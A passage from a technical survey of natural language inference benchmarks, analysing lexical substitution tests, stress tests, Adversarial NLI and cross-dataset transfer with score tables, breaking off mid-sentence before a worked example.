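| | SNLI + MultiNLI | 84.9% | 65.8% | 19.1 |
| | SNLI + SciTail | 85.0% | 49.0% | 36.0 |
| ESIM | SNLI | 87.9% | 65.6% | 22.3 |
| | SNLI + MultiNLI | 86.3% | 74.9% | 11.4 |
| | SNLI + SciTail | 88.3% | 67.7% | 20.6 |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | SNLI | 86.0% | 62.2% | 23.8 |
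| | SNLI + MultiNLI | 84.6% | 68.2% | 16.4 |
| | SNLI + SciTail | 85.0% | 60.1% | 24.9 |
| KIM | SNLI | 88.6% | 83.5% | 5.1 |
| WordNet baseline | none | – | 85.8% | – |

Glockner and colleagues give the range of drops as 11 to 33 points, which leaves out the 36.0-point drop for Decomposable Attention with SciTail and the 5.1-point drop for KIM. Adding MultiNLI to the training data improved all three models that don't use WordNet by 6 to 14 points. Adding SciTail, a much smaller set built from science questions, made little difference. *Sentence Embeddings in NLI with Iterative Refinement Encoders* (2018) reports 65.1% and 65.6% for two other sentence encoders trained on SNLI, about the same as ESIM.

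The WordNet baseline uses only the swapped words. It predicts "entailment" if the new word is a synonym or hypernym of the old one, "neutral" if it is more specific, and "contradiction" if the two are antonyms or share a nearby hypernym. This rule suits the test unusually well because Glockner and colleagues chose co-hyponyms that exclude each other. Co-hyponyms in ordinary text are often compatible. For example, "singer" and "guitarist" are both kinds of musician, and one person can be both.

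In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Enhanced with External Knowledge*, Chen, Ling and colleagues (2017) added WordNet relations to ESIM to make the Knowledge-based Inference Model (KIM). KIM takes five numbers for each pair of words, one from each sentence. Three are 1 or 0, for whether the words are synonyms, antonyms or co-hyponyms. The other two, one for each direction, measure whether one word is a more general term for the other. They are calculated as 1 − n/8, where n is the number of steps between the words in WordNet. For example, "dog" and "canid" are one step apart and get 0.875.

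KIM uses these numbers when it aligns words, compares the aligned words and combines the comparisons. When Chen and colleagues trained it on all of SNLI, only the comparison step gained significantly from them. KIM's accuracy is 0.6 points higher than ESIM's on SNLI's test set (88.6% to 88.0%) but 17.9 points higher on the single-word test. So this knowledge hardly helps on SNLI's test set, at least once a model has half a million training pairs. When Chen and colleagues trained the models on only about 4,000 pairs, the WordNet features raised accuracy from 62.4% to 72.6%.

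### Which words the models get wrong

Accuracy varies enormously with the type of word. These are some of the categories, for models trained on SNLI:

| Words swapped | Pairs | Decomposable Attention | ESIM | KIM | WordNet baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours (red, blue) | 699 | 85.0% | 96.1% | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Antonyms (loves, dislikes) | 1,147 | 41.6% | 70.4% | 86.5% | 95.5% |
| Drinks (lemonade, beer) | 731 | 52.9% | 63.7% | 96.6% | 94.8% |
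| Countries (Mexico, Peru) | 613 | 15.2% | 25.4% | 70.8% | 100.0% |
| Ordinals (fifth, 16th) | 663 | 2.1% | 21.0% | 56.6% | 40.7% |
| Planets (Mars, Venus) | 60 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 100.0% |
| Synonyms (happy, joyful) | 894 | 97.5% | 99.7% | 92.1% | 70.5% |

Glockner and colleagues suspected the word embeddings. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, and people write much the same things about Mexico as about Peru. A model that matches words by similarity may therefore treat the two as near-synonyms. Decomposable Attention should suffer most, because it doesn't adjust its embeddings during training. They grouped its accuracy on contradictions by the cosine similarity of the swapped words' vectors, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction:

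| Similarity of the swapped words | Decomposable Attention's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 46.2% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 42.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 37.5% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 29.7% |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 20.2% |

For ESIM, which does adjust its embeddings, they counted how many contradictions in the training data had the original word in the premise and its replacement in the hypothesis:

| Training contradictions with the pair | ESIM's accuracy |
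|---|---|
| None | 40.2% |
| 1 to 4 | 70.6% |
| 5 to 9 | 91.4% |
| 10 to 49 | 92.1% |
| 50 to 99 | 97.5% |
| 100 or more | 98.5% |

Neither analysis controls for the other, and similarity between word vectors can't be the whole explanation. "Red" and "blue" presumably have similar vectors, yet Decomposable Attention gets 85.0% on colours, which are common in SNLI. On countries, the Residual-Stacked-Encoder gets 66.2% and ESIM gets 25.4%, although both start from the same vectors.

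The frequency result is the more useful of the two, because it shows that ESIM can learn that two words exclude each other if they appear together a few times in its training data. But fifty countries make 2,450 ordered pairs, so covering each pair five times would take more than 12,000 contradictions about countries alone. A person who knows that Peru and Mexico are different countries doesn't need these examples.

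It's also unclear whether ESIM learns from them that two words are opposites, or only that one word in the premise and the other in the hypothesis go with contradiction. *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models* (2018) proposes two ways to tell. One is to swap the words, so that a model trained on "sunset" in the premise and "sunrise" in the hypothesis is tested on the opposite order. The other is to use word pairs whose usual training label is wrong for the test sentences. Glockner and colleagues' frequency analysis can't separate the two explanations because it covers only contradictions, for which both lead to the same answer.

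### What 87.4% for a constant answer means

Of the 8,193 pairs, 7,164 are contradictions, 982 are entailments and 47 are neutral. A program that always answers "contradiction" would score 87.4%, more than any system Glockner and colleagues tested, including the two that use WordNet.

The neural models had trained mostly on SNLI, where always answering "contradiction" would score only 33% on the test set, so their training hadn't taught them to favour that answer. ESIM's score of 65.6% therefore doesn't mean that it is worse than useless. But a model could raise its score on the new test by answering "contradiction" more often, without learning anything about words, and the overall accuracy wouldn't reveal this. Glockner and colleagues warn in a footnote that the bias towards contradiction makes the set unsuitable for training or as a main test of entailment.

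Scoring each label separately fixes most of this. Li and colleagues trained several models on SNLI and reported recall, the share of pairs with a given label that the model labels correctly. The last column below averages recall on entailments and contradictions, leaving out the neutral pairs because there are too few to be informative.

| Model | Entailments | Contradictions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
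| Always "contradiction" | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| ESIM | 99.4% | 46.6% | 73.0% |
| GPT (2018) | 84.9% | 72.6% | 78.8% |
| KIM | 97.3% | 79.0% | 88.2% |
| BERT | 98.0% | 93.0% | 95.5% |

KIM's recall is 32 points higher than ESIM's on contradictions and only 2 points lower on entailments. If KIM had simply predicted "contradiction" more often, its recall on entailments should have fallen much further. This supports Glockner and colleagues' main conclusion that ESIM lacks lexical knowledge that KIM has. The exact size of the gap is less certain, because ESIM's overall accuracy varies between studies. Li and colleagues' recall figures imply about 53%, while Glockner and colleagues got 65.6% and Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*, got 68.7%. Differences of a few points between models on this test therefore mean very little.

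### Synonyms and the overlap rule

Glockner and colleagues concluded that word overlap probably explains the high scores on synonyms, so ESIM's 99.7%, compared with 70.5% for the WordNet baseline, may not be an exception to its poor knowledge of words. The premise and hypothesis in this test share nearly every word, so a model that treats overlap as entailment, the shortcut McCoy and colleagues described, will label synonyms correctly but contradictions incorrectly.

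ESIM's errors fit this explanation. Li and colleagues' precision and recall figures imply that it missed about 3,800 contradictions and labeled about 3,300 of them entailment, far more than the half expected if it had guessed at random between the two wrong labels.

Another test swapped the premise and the hypothesis. This is no use for synonyms, because "sad" and "unhappy" entail each other in either order, and only 32 of the 982 entailments held in just one direction. On those 32, a model that understands the words should stop answering "entailment" after the swap. BERT's rate of "entailment" answers fell by 97 percentage points, KIM's by 78 and ESIM's by 25. With so few pairs, the exact figures are unreliable, but the gap between BERT and ESIM amounts to 23 of the 32 pairs.

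The same tendency appears in a test with a different balance of labels. *SherLIiC* (Schmitt and Schütze, 2019) contains 3,985 pairs of statements that keep the same two participants but change the relation between them. For example, "is president of" entails "is representing" when the participants are a person and a place. Only a third of the pairs are entailments. ESIM, trained on MultiNLI, correctly labeled 83% of these, but only 39% of its "entailment" answers were correct. Its F1 for entailment was 0.531, barely above the 0.499 that the paper reports for answering "entailment" every time.

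### Pretrained models and a gentler test

BERT largely solved Glockner and colleagues' test within about a year. *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (Chien and Kalita, 2019) reports scores of 92.2% for the smaller version and 94.2% for the larger one. Both were fine-tuned on MultiNLI, so they had never trained on the SNLI premises in the test. Richardson and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on SNLI instead and got almost the same score, 94.3%. Most of the knowledge the test requires therefore seems to come from pretraining on ordinary text. Li and colleagues found that BERT could contrast "sun-lit" with "moon-lit", a pair that WordNet doesn't contain.

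Pretrained word embeddings may hold more of this knowledge than ESIM's scores suggest. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) tested models on another set of word substitutions, some under negation. After fine-tuning on examples of the task, models that started from either BERT or GloVe vectors succeeded, even without training on SNLI. Models that started from neither failed. So GloVe vectors contained enough information about how the substituted words were related, but models needed training examples that made them use it.

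A more recent test removes the overlap problem by changing the same word in both sentences. Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025), in *MERGE*, took pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI and used language models to suggest replacements for nouns, verbs and adjectives shared by the premise and hypothesis. They kept those that were at least as probable in context as the original word. If "girl" becomes "woman" in both sentences, the reasoning and the label should stay the same. This test is much easier for models because it leaves most of the old cues in place, and a hypothesis-only model still gets 57% on the SNLI variants.

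Fine-tuned models and the language models Gemma-2-9b and Llama-3.1-8B scored about as well on individual variants as on the original pairs. Zgreabăn and colleagues then counted an original pair as correct only if the model got a minimum share of its variants right. For most models, this score fell below their accuracy on the original pairs once the required share passed about 50%. Zgreabăn and colleagues take this as evidence of poor generalisation.

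That crossing point is almost guaranteed. If a model gets every variant right for 80% of the pairs and half of the variants right for the other 20%, its ordinary accuracy is 90%. Its stricter score is 100% when the required share is 50% or less and 80% when the share is higher, so it crosses 90% at the halfway mark. If every pair has the same number of variants, the average of the stricter score over all required shares equals ordinary accuracy on the variants. The stricter score must therefore be below ordinary accuracy when every variant has to be right, unless the model gets all or none of each pair's variants right. The crossing shows that the models are inconsistent, but the severity depends on how far the score falls when nearly all the variants must be right.

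## Entailment stress tests built from a model's own errors

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) turned each common type of mistake made by a working model into a recipe for making new pairs. They called the results stress tests, after the engineering practice of running a system beyond its normal operating range. Glockner and colleagues had instead decided in advance which ability to test.

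The model was the Residual-Stacked-Encoder, the sentence encoder that Glockner and colleagues also tested. In 2017 it won a competition for models of this kind on MultiNLI. Naik and colleagues read a sample of the pairs it got wrong and sorted them by likely cause. Six of the causes became tests:

| Likely cause of the error | Share of errors | Recipe for the test | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 29% | Add "and true is true" to the hypothesis | Distraction |
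| Negation | 13% | Add "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | Distraction |
| Antonyms | 5% | Copy a sentence and replace one word with its opposite | Competence |
| Numbers | 4% | Change a number in a sentence from an algebra problem | Competence |
| Length mismatch | 3% | Add "and true is true" five times to the premise | Distraction |
| Bad grammar or spelling | 3% | Misspell one word of the hypothesis | Noise |

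Of the remaining errors, some needed knowledge about the world (12%), some were ambiguous even to people (6%), and 26% had no obvious cause.

Sorting errors like this involves some guesswork. If a model wrongly answers "entailment" for a pair with many shared words, the overlap may have caused the error, but the model also gets many pairs with high overlap right. The distraction and noise tests check such guesses by adding the suspected cause to existing pairs and changing nothing else.

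Each problem's share of the errors also depends on how often it comes up in MultiNLI. The Residual-Stacked-Encoder gets about 26% of MultiNLI pairs wrong, and antonyms account for 5% of those errors, so they lower its accuracy by little more than one point. A model could therefore do very badly on antonyms and still rank first on MultiNLI.

### The scores

Naik and colleagues tested six sentence encoders, all trained on MultiNLI. Five use recurrent networks. The sixth, CBOW, just combines the word embeddings of a sentence, so it ignores word order. Here is their accuracy in percent, using the tests made from MultiNLI's matched development set (there is only one version of the number test):

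| Model | MultiNLI | Antonyms | Numbers | Overlap | Negation | Length | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 74.2 | 15.1 | 21.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 | 48.2 | 51.1 |
| Gated-attention encoder | 73.7 | 11.6 | 30.3 | 58.3 | 52.4 | 63.7 | 68.3 |
| Refined-attention encoder | 71.3 | 36.4 | 30.2 | 53.7 | 49.5 | 48.6 | 66.6 |
| InferSent | 70.3 | 14.4 | 28.8 | 50.0 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 58.3 |
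| BiLSTM | 70.2 | 13.2 | 31.3 | 57.0 | 51.4 | 49.7 | 65.0 |
| CBOW | 63.5 | 6.3 | 30.3 | 53.6 | 43.7 | 48.0 | 60.3 |

The Residual-Stacked-Encoder has the best score on MultiNLI and the worst on four of the six tests. This may be partly a selection effect, because the tests were designed from its errors. Tests designed from CBOW's errors might have been harder for CBOW. But every model does much worse on most of the tests than on MultiNLI, so the weaknesses aren't limited to the Residual-Stacked-Encoder.

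### Competence tests: antonyms and numbers

The competence tests contain pairs that a model can't label reliably without a particular ability. For the antonym test, Naik and colleagues replaced a noun or adjective with its opposite. One premise describes a joint venture justifying itself by failure, and the hypothesis replaces failure with success.

Scores on this test range from 36.4% down to 3.6%, which is CBOW's score on the version made from the mismatched set. Random guessing among three labels would get 33%. A model can score far below that because every pair is labeled "contradiction", so its score is the share of pairs for which it predicts "contradiction". The two sentences in each pair differ by only one word, and opposites such as "failure" and "success" tend to have similar vectors, so CBOW produces nearly the same vector for both sentences. A model that has learned to treat similar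 sentences as entailment will be wrong almost every time.

High scores are also hard to interpret because every example has the same label. A program that always answers "contradiction" scores 100%, so the refined-attention encoder's 36.4% might mean that it recognizes more antonyms than the other models, or only that it predicts contradiction more often. Glockner and colleagues' test has a similar problem, but it includes entailments made with synonyms, which help separate the two explanations.

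Some of the labels are also questionable. "Old friends came to the party" and "New friends came to the party" can both be true of the same party. Swapping in an antonym guarantees a contradiction only if the two sentences are about the same thing.

The number test has 7,596 pairs, divided equally among the three labels. In one pair, the premise is that Tim has 350 pounds of cement in bags of various sizes, which entails the hypothesis that he has less than 750 pounds. Changing the hypothesis to "more than 750 pounds" makes the pair a contradiction. Swapping the premise and hypothesis of the entailed pair makes it neutral, because someone with less than 750 pounds may or may not have 350. These pairs require only a comparison of two numbers, not algebra. All six models also scored below 33% on this test.

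Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, found a serious flaw in this test. Three rules that ignore the numbers label about 82% of the pairs correctly. The rules check only whether "more than" or "less than" appears in the premise, the hypothesis or neither, and assign one label to each case. By the paper's counts, a program that looked for those phrases in the hypothesis alone could label about 66% of the pairs correctly.

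An ordinary hypothesis-only check doesn't reveal the flaw. *EQUATE* (Ravichander, Naik and colleagues, 2019) reused the number test as a "synthetic sanity check" and reported 31.2% for a hypothesis-only classifier, but that classifier was trained on MultiNLI, which doesn't contain this test's cues. The paper also introduced Q-REAS, a program that extracts the quantities from both sentences and compares them arithmetically. Q-REAS scored 63.3%, compared with 36.9% for BERT. The three rules that never look at the numbers scored 19 points higher than Q-REAS.

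A low score on the number test is still good evidence that a model isn't comparing numbers, since a model that could do so reliably would get most of these pairs right. A high score is much weaker evidence that a model is comparing numbers, particularly if it has trained on similar pairs. When Liu and colleagues trained ESIM on 100 such pairs, its performance gap disappeared, which they attributed to rules like their own.

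Ravichander and colleagues also tried a more natural test of the same ability. They took entailed pairs from news stories and changed a number in the hypothesis to make 218 contradictions. In one, the premise mentions 79 deaths, but the hypothesis says that 80 people died. GPT's accuracy fell from 72.0% on the original pairs to 51.2% on the altered ones, while Q-REAS's rose from 75.4% to 98.1%. All the altered pairs are contradictions, so a bias towards that label could again inflate a score. But GPT's fall suggests that it had labelled many of the original pairs correctly without using the numbers much.

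### Distraction tests: adding a tautology

The distraction tests require no new ability. Naik and colleagues took existing MultiNLI pairs and used "and" to join a tautology, a statement that is true in every situation, to one of the sentences. Each pair keeps its original label.

Adding a tautology to either sentence with "and" can't change the label, because the label depends only on the situations in which each sentence is true. If B is always true, "A and B" is true in exactly the same situations as A.

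For example, one MultiNLI premise is "Possibly no other country has had such a turbulent history", and it entails the hypothesis "The country's history has been turbulent". This is how the pair looks in the three tests:

| Test | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Unchanged | The country's history has been turbulent and true is true. |
| Negation | Unchanged | The country's history has been turbulent and false is not true. |
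| Length mismatch | The original sentence, then "and true is true" five times | Unchanged |

In the original pair, the premise contains three of the hypothesis's six words ("history", "has" and "turbulent"). Adding "and true is true" to the hypothesis makes that three of ten. A model that treats low overlap as a sign that the sentences are unrelated may switch from "entailment" to "neutral".

Adding new words to the hypothesis tests only half of the problem that the error study identified. The Residual-Stacked-Encoder also answered "entailment" too often when the premise and hypothesis shared many words, which this test can't check. Liu and colleagues describe the test as exploiting sensitivity to high overlap, but the added words lower the overlap. HANS can be used to test for the high-overlap error, because each premise contains every word of its hypothesis.

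The negation test targets the contradiction cue that Gururangan and colleagues found in words such as "no" and "never". The Residual-Stacked-Encoder's accuracy falls from 74.2% to 39.5% on it, a loss of about 35 points. But the phrase added in the negation test also lowers word overlap, so the word overlap test, which adds a phrase without negation, can serve as a rough control. The model gets 47.2% on that test, a loss of 27 points, which leaves about 8 points for the negation itself. The same subtraction leaves between 3 points (InferSent) and 10 points (CBOW) for the other models. For every model except CBOW, most of the loss seems to come from adding a strange phrase rather than from the negation.

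On the length mismatch test, the six sentence encoders lost between 10 and 26 points. ESIM, which isn't a sentence encoder, lost only about 2.5 points when Liu and colleagues tested it. This is probably because a sentence encoder has to fit the twenty additional words into the same vector as the premise, while ESIM can match the hypothesis to the relevant part of the premise.

### Is "and true is true" a fair test?

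One could object that a model's failure on "The country's history has been turbulent and true is true" is weak evidence of how it would handle real English, since nobody writes such sentences. Adding "and true is true" logically leaves the label unchanged, but a reader might wonder whether the speaker meant something by it, and so may interpret the sentence differently.

Naik and colleagues reply that people can handle the sentences. Human agreement was 91% on the word overlap test and 85% on the length test. Human accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs is about 92%, though agreement and accuracy may not be strictly comparable. By this comparison, the tautology in the hypothesis lowers human performance by only about 1 point, while the models lose between 10 and 27 points. The repeated tautology in the length test seems to lower human performance by about 7 points. The Residual-Stacked-Encoder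 loses far more, at 26 points, but the gated-attention encoder loses only 10, so the length test is the less convincing of the two.

This reply answers only the part of the objection about labels. People can ignore a meaningless phrase because they have come across many odd sentences, but a model trained on MultiNLI has probably never seen a sentence end like this. It might fail because of low overlap, or simply because the text is unfamiliar.

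Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020) present evidence against the overlap explanation, at least for pretrained models, in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*. They added "and true is true" between one and five times to the premise or the hypothesis and tested XLNet, a pretrained model from the same period as BERT. Adding it to the premise made almost no difference. Adding it once to the hypothesis lowered accuracy by about 20%, but further repetitions brought accuracy back almost to its original level. Every repetition lowers the overlap further, so if low overlap were the cause, accuracy should have kept falling.

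The errors on the negation test don't fit the expected shortcut either. If the models treated "not" as a sign of contradiction, most of the errors should be pairs wrongly labelled as contradictions. Aspillaga and colleagues found that BERT and XLNet mostly mislabelled entailments as neutral, while RoBERTa mostly mislabelled neutral pairs as entailments. Both distraction tests therefore show that irrelevant words can change these models' answers, but we can't reliably tell from a test's name which property of the words is responsible.

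*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a collection of altered test examples, reuses this method. The researchers had people check the output of automatic attacks, and about 90% of those examples were invalid or ambiguous. They exempted the tautologies from this check because their labels are correct by definition, though they acknowledged that the added phrases may make sentences less acceptable. The exemption is logically sound, but the 85% agreement on the length test is a reason to check anyway.

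*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) uses six phrases chosen at random, including "and no square is a circle". This is better than using a single phrase, because a model can't fail the whole test over one odd string of words. But one of the six, "and history never change", is ungrammatical and not a tautology, so the argument for keeping the label doesn't apply to it.

### Testing whether a model understands negation

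A model could pass the negation test by ignoring everything after the last "and", and it could fail even if it understands "not" in ordinary sentences. A test of whether models understand negation needs examples where the negation affects the correct answer.

Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020) report in *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation* that negations are rare in existing entailment datasets and that removing one often leaves the label unchanged. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) describes the tests they built in response. They took pairs from the RTE challenges, SNLI and MultiNLI and negated the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both, which gives three new pairs for each original.

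"The dog barked" entails "The dog made a noise". Negating only the hypothesis makes the pair a contradiction. Negating only the premise makes it neutral, because a dog that didn't bark may have growled. Negating both also makes it neutral, for the same reason. A rule based only on the presence of "not" therefore can't label all three pairs correctly. These pairs need new labels, whereas adding a tautology leaves the original labels correct, so a program can reuse them. That is a large part of why distraction tests are so easy to make.

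### The noise test: misspelled words

For the noise test, Naik and colleagues picked a random word in the hypothesis and either swapped two adjacent letters or replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. One hypothesis became "I have disobeyed your ordets".

Four of the six models lose only 3 to 5 points. InferSent loses 12 and the Residual-Stacked-Encoder 23, a surprisingly large drop for one misspelled word. A model that looks up whole words in a fixed list of embeddings may have no entry for "ordets" and so has to work without it. If the label depends on that word, correct reasoning about the rest of the sentence won't recover the answer. The gated-attention encoder reads individual letters, which should help in principle, but it loses about as much as the plain BiLSTM, which doesn't read them.

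The noise test therefore measures how well a model handles damaged input, and gives little evidence of whether it can draw inferences from clean text. Some of its labels may also be wrong, because a typo can change a sentence's meaning. The letters "t" and "r" are neighbours on an English keyboard, so one slip can turn "The man washed his cat" into "The man washed his car".

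## Moving from one entailment dataset to another

HANS and the stress tests alter sentences by fixed rules, so their designers know roughly what each test measures. Researchers can also test a model on a dataset that other people made for their own purposes. Such a dataset has more natural variety, but a low score on it is harder to explain because its sentences, label proportions and labelling rule may all differ from those of the training data.

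### SICK, SciTail and the RTE sets

SICK contains 9,840 pairs of simple sentences. The sentences come from two collections of descriptions, one of photos and one of video clips (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2018, *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*). A program produced pairs whose relation depends on logical features such as negation, "or" and relative clauses, and crowdworkers judged the pairs. For example, "A person, who is riding a bike, is wearing gear which is black" entails "A biker is wearing gear which is black". SICK's makers wanted to test methods that compute the meaning of a sentence from the vectors of its words.

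SciTail has 27,026 pairs made from science exams, each labeled either entailment or neutral. Glockner and colleagues point out that its sentences mostly state facts, while SNLI's describe scenes.

The RTE sets come from a series of public challenges that began before SNLI. The version in GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, has two labels. *Targeted Adversarial Training for Natural Language Understanding* (2021) lists about 2,500 training pairs for it, less than 1% of the number in MultiNLI's training set.

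### Adversarial NLI

To build *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI), Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) showed each crowdworker a short passage and a target label, and asked for a hypothesis that fitted the label but that a model would get wrong. After each attempt, the worker saw the model's probability for each label and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. Workers who succeeded also explained why the model might have failed.

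Two other people then judged each successful hypothesis, and a third broke ties. The development and test sets contain only examples that fooled the model and had their labels confirmed. The training set also includes the failed attempts.

After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model on the new data and asked workers to fool it. From the second round on, they picked a model at random from several for each turn, so that workers couldn't rely on a quirk of one training run.

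| Round | Model to fool | Source of passages | Training pairs | Hypotheses that fooled the model | Fooled it and confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI | Wikipedia | 16,946 | 29.7% | 18.3% |
| 2 | RoBERTa, with round 1 and a fact-checking dataset added | Wikipedia | 45,460 | 16.6% | 8.1% |
| 3 | RoBERTa, with round 2 added | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, how-to guides, RTE | 100,459 | 17.5% | 8.6% |

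RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scores 92.6% on SNLI but 31.1% on ANLI, where random guessing would get 33%. This drop is a poor measure of how often the model fails on new text, because the ANLI test set leaves out every hypothesis that the target model labeled correctly. In round 1, the target model was BERT, and its answer matched the writer's label for 70% of the hypotheses, even though the writers were trying to fool it.

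The effect of this selection is easy to see when two models have the same training data:

| Trained on SNLI and MultiNLI | MultiNLI | ANLI round 1 | ANLI round 2 | ANLI round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.7% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa | 90.8% | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |

BERT scores zero on round 1 of ANLI because that round kept only examples BERT got wrong. RoBERTa outperforms BERT on MultiNLI but scores lower than BERT on rounds 2 and 3, where the writers were trying to fool RoBERTa. ANLI therefore isn't a fair test for comparing the models it targeted with other models.

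ANLI also has its own cues. A hypothesis-only RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scores between 29% and 33% on the three rounds, so the cues in those datasets don't help on ANLI. That makes sense, because a hypothesis with a familiar cue to the right label would seldom have led the model to a wrong answer. But when Nie and colleagues added ANLI to the training data, the hypothesis-only model scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8%. RoBERTa scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4% when it was also given the passage, so adding the passage raised the score by only 2.6 and 1.6 points in the last two rounds. Nie and colleagues attribute these small gains to the difficulty of the test.

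Nie and colleagues also reserved some writers for the test set, to see whether models learn individual writing habits, as Geva and colleagues had found. RoBERTa trained on all the data scored 53.7% on the whole test set and 49.7% on the reserved writers' examples. Nie and colleagues call the difference negligible, but it is probably a small effect of training on examples by the other writers. RoBERTa trained without ANLI scored about the same on both (31.1% and 31.4%), so the reserved examples don't seem to be harder in themselves.

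### What happens to models trained on SNLI or MultiNLI

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained six models on SNLI, on MultiNLI and on both together, then tested them on datasets not used in training. BiLSTM-max and HBMP are sentence encoders, and ESIM + ELMo adds word vectors from an early pretrained language model to ESIM. The MultiNLI scores are from its matched development set.

| Model | SNLI to SNLI | SNLI to MultiNLI | SNLI to SICK | MultiNLI to MultiNLI | MultiNLI to SNLI | MultiNLI to SICK |
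|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-max | 86.1% | 55.7% | 54.5% | 73.1% | 63.8% | 54.1% |
| HBMP | 86.6% | 56.3% | 53.1% | 73.2% | 65.3% | 54.1% |
| ESIM | 88.0% | 59.2% | 54.3% | 76.8% | 66.4% | 47.9% |
| KIM | 88.6% | 61.7% | 55.8% | 77.3% | 68.5% | 50.9% |
| ESIM + ELMo | 88.6% | 64.2% | 56.7% | 80.2% | 69.1% | 51.4% |
| BERT | 90.4% | 75.5% | 56.9% | 84.0% | 80.4% | 55.0% |

The gaps range from 3.6 points (BERT trained on MultiNLI and tested on SNLI) to 33.7 (ESIM trained on SNLI and tested on SICK). KIM's WordNet features added 18 points on Glockner and colleagues' single-word test but add only two or three between SNLI and MultiNLI. Most errors on a whole dataset evidently have causes other than not knowing how words are related.

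Compared with the same model trained on the target dataset, all six models lose more accuracy moving from MultiNLI to SNLI than from SNLI to MultiNLI. BERT scores 10.0 points lower on SNLI when trained on MultiNLI, and 8.5 points lower on MultiNLI when trained on SNLI. For ESIM the losses are 21.6 and 17.6 points. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis instead compare each trained model's scores on the two test sets. Every model has a smaller gap between those scores when trained on MultiNLI, which they take as evidence that training on several genres helps. The comparison with a model trained on the target dataset is fairer because SNLI is the easier test, which narrows the gap for models trained on MultiNLI and widens it for models trained on SNLI.

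After training on SNLI, no model in the table scores higher on SICK than always giving the dataset's most common label. That baseline scores 56.9% by Poliak and colleagues' figures, and BERT gets exactly the same. Training BERT on SNLI and MultiNLI together raises its score to only 59.1%.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *GLUE-X*, repeated this kind of test with 19 pretrained models of 11 million to 774 million parameters. They fine-tuned each model on MultiNLI and reported one combined score for MultiNLI's mismatched set, SNLI and SICK. The combined scores range from 69.7% to 77.6%, but the gap between in-distribution and combined scores varies little, from 11.4 to 13.2 points.

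A gap that varies little between models probably comes largely from the test sets. If the combined score weights the three sets equally, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's results for BERT imply a gap of about 11 points, the average of roughly 0 for mismatched, 3.6 for SNLI and 29.0 for SICK. SICK would then account for nearly all of the gap.

People had trouble with these tests too. Yang and colleagues gave annotators instructions and a few examples from the training dataset, then had them label 1,000 examples from each unfamiliar dataset. On the three MultiNLI tests, the annotators matched the official labels 84.1% of the time. The best model, XLNet, was 6.5 percentage points behind.

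Models fine-tuned on RTE were also tested on two unfamiliar datasets, SciTail and HANS. The smaller BERT model's accuracy fell from 66.8% on RTE to 59.5% on the unfamiliar datasets, and the largest T5 model's fell from 89.9% to 81.5%. The drops are similar, but T5 is far more accurate on both RTE and the unfamiliar datasets. RTE has only 2,500 training pairs, so most of what a model can do on it has to come from pretraining.

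Models trained on MultiNLI still score lower on SNLI than on MultiNLI. *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* studies distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". With standard distillation on MultiNLI, a DeBERTa-v3 student scored 82.0% on MultiNLI and 78.3% on SNLI, and a Qwen-2.5 student scored 81.9% and 78.3%. Both gaps are just under four points, about the same as BERT's in 2018. Both students also scored only about 52% on HANS, so a small drop on SNLI doesn't guarantee a small drop on other tests. The tables omit the teachers' scores, so they don't show how much robustness the students inherited.

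### When the labelling rule changes

SNLI's labels treat both sentences as describing the same event, so "The president visited Alabama" contradicts "The president visited Mississippi". Glockner and colleagues explain that traditional RTE datasets don't follow this rule, so the pair would be labeled neutral there. If such pairs make up 15% of a traditional RTE test set, a model that follows SNLI's rule perfectly can't score above 85%.

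Talman and Chatzikyriakidis print a random sample of errors and suggest that SICK uses a narrower, more logical idea of contradiction. In one pair, the premise has a young child running over fallen leaves, and the hypothesis has a young child lying on a road covered in dead leaves. SICK labels the pair neutral, because there could be two children. BERT, trained on SNLI, answered "contradiction", which is correct under SNLI's rule that both sentences describe one event. The sample includes three other neutral pairs that BERT called contradictions, and all three would be contradictions under that rule.

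SICK doesn't apply the narrower rule consistently, though, so no model could learn from SNLI which label to expect. SICK labels a pair of sentences as neutral when one describes a cowboy cornering a barrel and the other a cowgirl doing the same, but as a contradiction when one describes a blond child going down a slide and the other a dark-haired child.

Other errors in the sample are clearly model mistakes, because they are wrong under either rule. BERT predicted "neutral" for the pair "There is no one typing" and "Someone is typing on a keyboard", and "contradiction" for a pair in which a man is knocked off a horse and someone falls off a horse.

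### What merging two labels does to a score

Merging neutral and contradiction into "not entailment", as Arora and colleagues did for their comparisons with RTE, can change a score a great deal. Suppose that a model gives these answers on 300 pairs (the numbers are invented):

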